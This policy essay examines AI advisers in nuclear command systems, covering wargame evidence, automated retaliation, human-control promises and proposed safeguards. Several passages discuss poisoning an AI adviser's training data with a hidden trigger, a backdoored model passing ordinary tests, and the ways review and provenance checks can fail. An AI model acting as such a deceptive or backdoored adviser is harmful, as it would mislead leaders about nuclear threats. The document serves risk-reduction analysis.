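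A state can show its nuclear weapons to a rival without making them much less useful. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, and the missiles could still destroy American cities. This openness helps prevent war because both sides have a similar idea of how much they would lose by fighting.

A cyberattack depends on secrecy. If the attacker describes it in enough detail to be believed, the victim can usually repair the weakness. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, took years to develop, but engineers produced patches within weeks of its discovery. The attacker therefore cannot use its advantage as a threat to avoid a war, even though it could use it to fight one. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

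In a crisis, both sides may refuse to back down, the attacker because it believes it has disabled the rival's deterrent and the rival because it believes its deterrent still works. They might compromise if both knew the truth, but the attacker cannot tell the rival without losing the advantage.

Gartzke and Lindsay set out what might follow, depending on whether the attack had succeeded and what the target knew:

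| | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Target believes there is a compromise it cannot repair | The attacker can bluff, or the target may feel it must use its weapons before losing them | The attacker can coerce the target, or the target may feel it must use its weapons before losing them |
| Target believes it has repaired a compromise | Hostility spirals | Hostility spirals |

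They thought the danger was greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side is more likely to get into its rival's systems, and the rival's small arsenal makes the attempt more tempting. The weaker side may be willing to take great risks because it wrongly thinks it can still retaliate.

An attacker may find it harder to check its control over an AI adviser than over a hacked communications link. If it poisoned a model's training data years earlier, it may not know whether the victim still uses that model or whether the trigger for the planted behavior will appear. The attacker could then misjudge its own strength as badly as the victim does.

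The victim can also remove the advantage quickly by no longer reading the adviser's reports, even though finding the backdoor may take months. If the attacker revealed the tampering, it could no longer hope to use the adviser to falsely reassure the victim, but the victim might go on distrusting its other AI tools. A rival could also claim to have poisoned a model it had never touched, which is the bluff in the table. The victim would struggle to disprove this because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests.

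Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* later stressed how difficult it would be to gain covert control of NC3. He thought that even failed attempts could cause organisations to break down, confuse decisions and lead governments to miscalculate.

### What players did with a secret advantage

The best evidence on how people behave in this situation comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

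The researchers told some teams that they had a way to break into the neighbour's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. They told some that the neighbour could do this to them, some that both were true, and the rest that neither was. The two cyberattacks were described in almost identical terms, as likely to succeed but with no certainty about how long they would work.

The players were much more confident about their own attack than about their rival's. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had a way into the rival's nuclear command and were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92 per cent of the teams that had a way in but were also vulnerable. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a way in included one in their plans anyway. Many players considered a cyberattack on nuclear command less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert.

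In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or stop them from launching. Twenty of these teams planned to use the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks on those forces, such as air strikes, and four left it out. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams that had a way in and no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of the teams that had both a way in and a weakness. No team without a way in used them.

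This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's concern about overconfident attackers. However, the percentages for nuclear use come from only a handful of teams, and the players had an unusually powerful weapon and no live opponent who could surprise them. A careful government might have less confidence in corrupting a rival's advice, which would be less certain to work than an attack that stopped the rival from launching. But the players were enthusiastic about a covert attack with uncertain effects, which suggests that not every government would be careful.

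### How the target might respond

The vulnerable teams behaved more cautiously than many theorists had predicted. Among players whose state was vulnerable and had no way to attack in return, about 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some said this was because they doubted their weapons would work. These teams were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario.

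This might encourage an attacker, since a rival that doubts its own systems may avoid a nuclear confrontation. But the players were worried about being unable to launch, while a leader with corrupted advice may have working weapons and no reliable idea of what is happening, which could be more dangerous. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the cyberattacks with the greatest risk of escalation are those that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions. She also distinguishes between deliberate nuclear use, inadvertent use that grows out of a conventional war, and accidents. An attacker who prevented deliberate use could still cause either of the others.

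The mildest response to suspected tampering is to disconnect the adviser. If officers still have direct data from the satellites and radars, they can go back to working without it and lose little except speed. Disconnecting a tool that writes intelligence summaries would be more disruptive. There might no longer be enough staff to read everything, and they would have to decide which earlier reports to discard. That confusion could help an attacker who planned to strike within hours, but one who had spent years gaining access would have lost it for a brief advantage.

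The target could also raise its alert level by sending submarines to sea, dispersing mobile launchers and getting bombers ready to take off. These steps would make its forces harder to destroy, undoing much of what an attacker might have hoped to gain. They would also make an accident more likely, and the attacker might mistake them for preparations to strike. In the wargame's second scenario, 81 per cent of all teams raised their nuclear alert level, so an attacker should expect this response in a serious crisis whether or not it has interfered with the target's computers.

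Delegating launch authority would be more dangerous. Many vulnerable teams in the wargame chose to let lower-ranking commanders launch or to automate the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. Under such an order, an attacker who meant only to confuse the rival's advisers could trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent, because a local commander might not be able to tell a corrupted intelligence report from an attack on the command system.

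Schneider and her colleagues found these plans among teams that weakness had otherwise made more restrained. A leader who is reluctant to use nuclear weapons can still approve an arrangement that makes an unintended launch more likely later. The attacker would see the restraint but might not learn of the arrangement in time.

### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built its own system, Perimetr, in case it lost its leaders. Once switched on, Perimetr used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

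This design would be fairly hard to trigger with false advice, because its sensors looked for physical effects of explosions that had already happened. An automated system that relied on early warning would be much easier to trigger, because a false report of incoming missiles could make it launch without anyone having the chance to doubt the report.

A state might still want such a system to make its threats more believable. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may not follow through, because the rival could retaliate. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer unless someone programmed it to consider the consequences. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. Their preprint, *Out of the Loop*, was published as an article in January 2026 under the title *Delegating Destruction*.

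Three survey experiments in Britain involved 800 members of the public, about 1,060 more in a second survey, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In some versions, Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear response. In others, he added that AI would launch that response automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

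In the first public survey, people put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when the response was automated. They were also more opposed to crossing Putin's line. A fifth strongly opposed it, compared with 11 per cent when humans made the decision. In the second survey, which used milder wording about the computer's role, automation again made the threat more credible but had no significant effect on people's willingness to defy it.

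The MPs gave almost the same odds of nuclear use, about 39 per cent, whether or not the threat was automated. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates in that case, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down before a machine. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The preprint's results for MPs support only the claim about backing down.

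Automation also had drawbacks. In the first survey, the public rated an accidental launch over 13 percentage points more likely with an automated system, though the MPs' answers showed no significant difference. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind also made the public more willing to spend money on defence and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

Participants in these experiments responded to a Russian threat made during an invasion, and they knew the crisis was imaginary, so the evidence does not show what a state would do after finding that a rival had corrupted its advisers. But the results suggest that automation might attract a frightened government, because retaliation would seem assured even if the leaders were deceived or killed, and because rivals might become more cautious. An attacker who pushed its victim into automating would face a state that was harder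 to bargain with and more likely to launch by mistake.

### Which of the four aims survives

Causing a false alarm is the least useful aim for a rival that wants to avoid nuclear war, and independent sensors would probably expose the alarm as false. An outsider trying to provoke a war between two other states would have to wait for a crisis and could not control how far the war spread.

False reassurance would bring the largest reward, but the attacker would have to keep the deception secret throughout. The most plausible version is a false intelligence summary days before an attack, when radar has no missiles to detect. A single reliable report from another source could still expose it. The attacker would not know whether such a report had reached the leader, so it would risk losing its own cities to retaliation.

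Delay is easier to achieve, but of little use on its own. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the Cold War that an East German intelligence officer learned of from classified documents. It reportedly included plans to jam Soviet communications just before an attack and to give Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay thought it unlikely that the United States would have planned this without also planning a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would eventually restore their communications and would expect an attack. A leader whose AI advisers had been confused would also eventually recover and expect an attack.

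The attacker's most plausible aim is to make the victim lose trust in its AI advisers. The attacker would not need to keep the operation secret or even have access to the system, and the victim already has reason to doubt language models because their outputs vary. But nothing in the wargames or experiments suggests that the attacker could choose how the victim would respond to that doubt.

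## Whether human control removes the exposure or moves it

Requiring a leader's order before any nuclear launch changes what an attacker has to do. Suppose two states have identical missiles, satellites, radars and warning software. In the automatic state, a computer launches the missiles whenever the software reports an attack with enough confidence. In the human-controlled state, the missiles launch only if the leader orders it.

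### Two states and one false warning

Suppose the software in both states reports 200 incoming missiles that do not exist. The state that retaliates automatically starts a nuclear war within minutes. In the human-controlled state, officers check the report against radar, confer, and brief a leader who can decide to wait. If leaders wrongly ordered retaliation in five of 100 such cases (an invented figure), requiring human control would prevent 95 wars.

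The requirement also makes it harder to attack the launch system directly. An intruder could make the automatic state launch by giving its computer a false missile count, but would have to forge an authenticated order from the leader to make the human-controlled state launch.

Now suppose that the missiles are real and an attacker has made the software report nothing. Neither state launches, because the automatic state's computer receives no alarm and the other state's leader is not told of the attack. Human control helps only if someone sees the radar data directly or learns of the attack in another way.

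A false intelligence summary could persuade one state's leader to keep submarines in port or to believe the next false alarm, but it could not make the other state's launch computer fire, because the computer doesn't take intelligence summaries as input. The difference would be smaller in practice, because people would have to decide when to switch on the automatic system, as they did with the Soviet Union's Perimetr, and they would use intelligence to decide.

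| Attack | Automatic state | Human-controlled state |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Launches | Launches only if the leader believes the alarm and orders it |
| Takeover of the launch computer | May launch | Needs a forged order as well |
| Suppressed warning of a real attack | Does not launch | Does not launch, unless people learn of the attack in another way |
| False intelligence summary | No direct effect on the computer | May change the leader's decision |

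An attacker who cannot cause or prevent a launch through the computer has to influence the leader instead, so the leader's information becomes a more valuable target. The overall danger can still fall. In the false-alarm example, every remaining war depends on what the leader believed, but there are five wars instead of 100.

Critics can therefore say that human control moves the exposure from the launch decision to the information behind it. This is a better description of how the two imagined states differ than of what the Biden–Xi statement does. Neither the United States nor China is known to have given a machine authority to launch, and the new exposure comes from adopting AI advisers, which the statement neither requires nor prevents. The statement would add to the danger only if it led governments to believe they had already dealt with the problem.

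### What the critics argue

Shanahan supports the promise but thinks it distracts from a harder problem. In a 2025 article, he warns that AI inside and outside the nuclear command system may create "false confidence in the information" on which leaders rely. He considers automated launch authority well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. A rule covering all the systems that contribute to a leader's picture of events is much harder to write. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many conventional systems feed into them.

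Shanahan's main technical concern is that errors could spread from one AI tool to another, so that a small early mistake has large consequences later. He expects adversaries to exploit this. They might fabricate recordings of leaders, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning indicators or even internal military messages. Officials may not have time during a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, so he wants them to study this beforehand. He is equally wary of people who dismiss a machine's contribution and trust their instincts.

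A second criticism concerns the test governments use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that questions of human control are "insufficient". It is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up. One leader might compare several independent assessments while another approved the only recommendation on the screen, and both would pass a test that required only that a human make the decision.

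Williams describes AI's potential role in nuclear operations as an emerging reality and cites its use in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, which is only indirect evidence. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, provides more direct evidence. Kimball quotes March 2026 testimony by Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. In the quoted passage, Correll does not say which of these tools, if any, inform nuclear decisions.

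A third objection is that nobody has agreed what the promise requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 people from government, research institutes and universities. They noted that four of the five officially recognised nuclear powers had endorsed human control, but without a shared understanding of what it meant in practice. The participants also knew of no process or measurements for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. One government could require officers to examine radar data while another required only a leader's signature, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

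Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which funded the workshop, wrote a background paper for it. He thought there would probably not be enough time in a nuclear crisis to verify an AI system's conclusions independently, and that people might be unlikely to contradict a system that reported a launch. The evidence for the second point is mixed. Petrov contradicted his computer, and the West Point cadets rejected most wrong advice, though they could check it themselves.

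Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the federation's work on global risks, gave an example of how presentation alone could influence a leader. A green box might read "missile fueling identified", while a flashing red one might read "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the red box would create far more urgency. An attacker could therefore influence the decision by changing only an alert's wording and colour, without falsifying any data, even though the leader would keep full authority to decide.

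Human involvement did not prevent the false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. Biddle stresses that the language model misled the American military under direct human supervision. But people also stopped the operation, so the case supports requiring human checks as well as the argument that having a person present is not enough.

### Why the promise may still be worth making

A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. This is fair for countries that had no plans to automate, but a rule against one cause of nuclear war can be useful even if it does nothing about the others.

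Most of the critics do not want governments to withdraw the promise. Kimball calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and Shanahan calls the Biden–Xi statement an important beginning. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the statement's greater value may have been in showing that major powers could agree on the subject at all. The article also proposes that Trump and Xi reaffirm the promise and then discuss how to handle AI errors.

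Other nuclear agreements have become harder to reach. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear or AI issues. A new research project at the University of Pennsylvania starts from this idea but has not yet shown which measures Washington and Beijing would accept.

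Russia has also moved closer to the other nuclear powers in its public statements. In a report for the 2026 review conference, quoted by Kimball, it said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. Russia described this as its existing practice and did not join the American, British and French promise. Still, all five recognised nuclear powers have now publicly endorsed some form of human control.

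The reply to the critics would fail if the promise of human control made governments complacent. No government is publicly known to have cited the promise as a reason not to examine its information systems. But the United States reaffirmed human control at the 2026 conference within months of Correll calling AI integral to STRATCOM's work, so it evidently considers human control compatible with that use of AI.

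### Whether a promise about "informing" decisions would close the gap

The Western promise of 2022 already covers actions "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. Washington considered asking many more countries to accept this language. According to Shanahan, the State Department's original draft of a declaration on responsible military AI said governments should keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version dropped this sentence and every other reference to nuclear weapons.

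The American report to the 2026 review conference went further in one respect. As Kimball quotes it, the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. Because this promise is not limited to "critical" actions, officials would find it harder to argue that it didn't cover an intelligence summary.

Even this wording would not guarantee a useful check, since the analyst who produced the false report about the Chinese ship was a human in the loop. A stronger promise would have to specify what the human in the loop must do, what evidence they must see, and whether they can stop a doubtful assessment from reaching the leader.

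Nobody could check everything an AI adviser had read. Suppose the adviser used 20,000 documents and images, and each took a person one minute to review. One analyst would need 333 hours, and 100 analysts would need more than three hours. Checking a random sample would be quicker but would often miss the deception. If five of the 20,000 items were false, a sample of 200 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them.

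Analysts would do better to start with the adviser's conclusion and check the few items that support it. An analyst could open ten sources in ten minutes and find, for example, that three reports of a missile exercise came from the same anonymous website. This check would not reveal evidence the adviser had left out, so other analysts would have to search for that without the adviser, perhaps using a short list of signs agreed before the crisis, such as whether submarines had left port or warheads had left storage.

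Missile warning officers already compare a satellite's warning with radar without inspecting every reading. People can therefore check information without reviewing all the raw data, provided that they can get some of the evidence by a route the AI does not control.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried more about AI output that supported a rapid decision and could not be validated than about output that people had time to validate. Governments could use this distinction to set a rule that an AI assessment nobody had been able to check could prompt people to look for more evidence, but could not count as confirmation of an attack. A state that planned to launch before enemy warheads landed would not welcome this rule, because it might lose its silo-based missiles while waiting for confirmation.

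Such a state could also give its leader more time. The workshop's participants pointed out that AI is only one way to do this, and that governments should compare it with changes to nuclear doctrine. Faster software might give a leader a few more minutes, while a decision not to launch on warning could give hours, if enough weapons would survive an attack. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Some participants also feared that AI would encourage leaders to decide faster, which would use up the time it was supposed to save.

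### What the proposed remedies could prevent

Recent proposals try to turn human control from a principle into working procedures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a summary of Darryl Scarborough's article in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, calls for security agreements that provide "operational safeguards" to make human launch authority meaningful. The same issue carried the September speech by Shanahan, who had hoped in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that Trump and Xi would begin to turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures to reduce risk. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, also wanted the two governments to move their discussions of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

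The table compares six possible measures. Some are established proposals, while others apply ordinary security practices to an AI adviser.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Reliance on AI that leaders do not know about | A well-hidden backdoor | Only that a review took place |
| Independent channels without AI | One corrupted tool controlling what leaders hear | Decoys and false documents that also fool people | No |
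| Records of where data came from | Altered data, or several reports based on one source | False material with a genuine record | No |
| Exercises with corrupted advice | Uncritical acceptance by staff | Deceptions that the organisers did not imagine | Only if it could send observers |
| Incident notification | An accident that looks like an attack | Corruption that nobody has noticed | It would see a notice, but not a failure to send one |
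| Promise not to interfere | The attack itself, if states keep the promise | Attackers outside the agreement | Rarely |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, with the aim of making nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one that the Pentagon commissioned in the early 1990s. Congress required another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

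Williams thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. A review that addressed this would have to examine information as well as equipment. Reviewers could trace each claim in a sample presidential briefing back through the people and software that had handled it. Shanahan wants a similar study of conventional systems to identify their most likely and most dangerous influences on nuclear decisions.

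The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for a standard way to assess AI in NC3. It notes that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. A common standard would help officials reject a risky tool before they depended on it.

Reviewers could still miss a backdoor. Qualified staff would also be hard to find. Williams says that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI. A rival could read a public report but could not tell what it left out. A state would still benefit from an honest review of its own systems, whatever its rival did.

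Kimball also proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that prevent AI from taking a step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, he wants AI that assists early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority. This would stop a false alarm from triggering a launch by itself, but it would not help an officer who believed the alarm.

To protect the officer, a state would need a route for information that bypasses the AI adviser. This could include direct displays from satellites and radars, and a small group of analysts who work without the tool and can raise disagreements with the leader. The workshop participants thought the United States had a chance to consider such design questions because it was still at an early stage of modernising NC3. Its old equipment could not yet support much advanced AI.

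The separate channel would be expensive to maintain. People who rarely work without AI may lose the ability to do so, which the workshop identified as a threat to human control. Other agencies might also send the analysts reports written with the same AI model, so the two channels would appear independent when they were not. A rival probably wouldn't get enough access to verify the arrangement, but the state could test it by switching off the AI during an exercise.

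A provenance record lists where a piece of data came from, who handled it and whether software changed it. Digital signatures can make later alterations easy to detect. The record could show that two apparently separate intelligence reports used the same satellite image, or that a language model had written a paragraph. Such a record would make it much easier to enforce Shanahan's proposal that officials disclose their use of generative AI.

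A valid signature does not make the data true. If an adversary built a dummy missile launcher, the satellite image of it would be authentic but misleading. A false article on a public website could also have an accurate record of its origin. Records would offer even less protection against poisoned pretraining data, because the real authors of web pages are often unknown.

Staff who have never seen an AI adviser fail have little reason to look for failures. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A military command could add a false claim to an AI-written summary during an exercise, without warning the participants, and record who noticed it and how long it took. Shanahan wants rigorous testing by "red teams", groups that play the enemy.

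These exercises could provide evidence about nuclear staff that the published experiments lack, but a command would need to run many of them. If participants caught the false advice in all of 30 comparable exercises, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 exercises without a failure.

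The organisers would also have to keep the false material away from live systems, to avoid another false alarm like the one a training tape caused in 1979. A state could invite foreign observers to a simplified exercise, but it would probably not show a rival which deceptions had worked.

In September 2026, Brookings, a Washington research institute, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives American and Chinese perspectives on what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. The same month, experts from a US–China dialogue warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring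 human control over consequential cyberattacks, and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

A hotline could help a government explain, before its rival retaliated, that an AI system had acted without orders, but it would not stop anyone from corrupting an adviser. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war is a useful precedent. It required each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either could create such a risk.

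Washington and Beijing could apply the same idea to the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. They would need to decide whether the channel covered intelligence software as well as warning systems. The victim might not want to report tampering, and the attacker could use the channel to deny responsibility. A government that received a reassuring message would still have to check it against other evidence.

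Under a promise not to interfere, rivals would agree not to attempt an attack, whereas the other measures help a state withstand or recover from one. States have accepted a comparable restriction before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to verify the other's compliance. New START, which has expired, contained a similar rule.

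Interference with an AI adviser would be much harder to detect than interference with a satellite. A state usually knows when it has lost contact with a satellite, but it may never discover who planted a false web page or poisoned training data. Even if investigators found an intruder in a command network, they might not know whether the intruder meant to alter information or only to copy it. An agreement that banned all access would avoid this ambiguity, but intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give up their view of a rival's nuclear preparations. One of Lin's five principles for AI and nuclear weapons concerns the difficulty of verifying international agreements.

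The promise would also have to define what counts as a command system. A narrow definition would leave out the intelligence tools that appear easiest to corrupt, while a broad one would cover much of a country's conventional military software, which states would probably find it hard not to attack during a war.

Non-interference does have the political advantage of letting the United States and China both keep using AI in NC3. RSIS's *AI NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls it unrealistic to expect them to limit their own use while relations are poor. A promise not to interfere would also suit a cautious attacker's interests, because a rival with corrupted information might launch by mistake. That incentive would be weakest in a government that believed it could disarm its rival. In the 2023 wargame, players with secret access to their neighbour's nuclear command usually used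 it.
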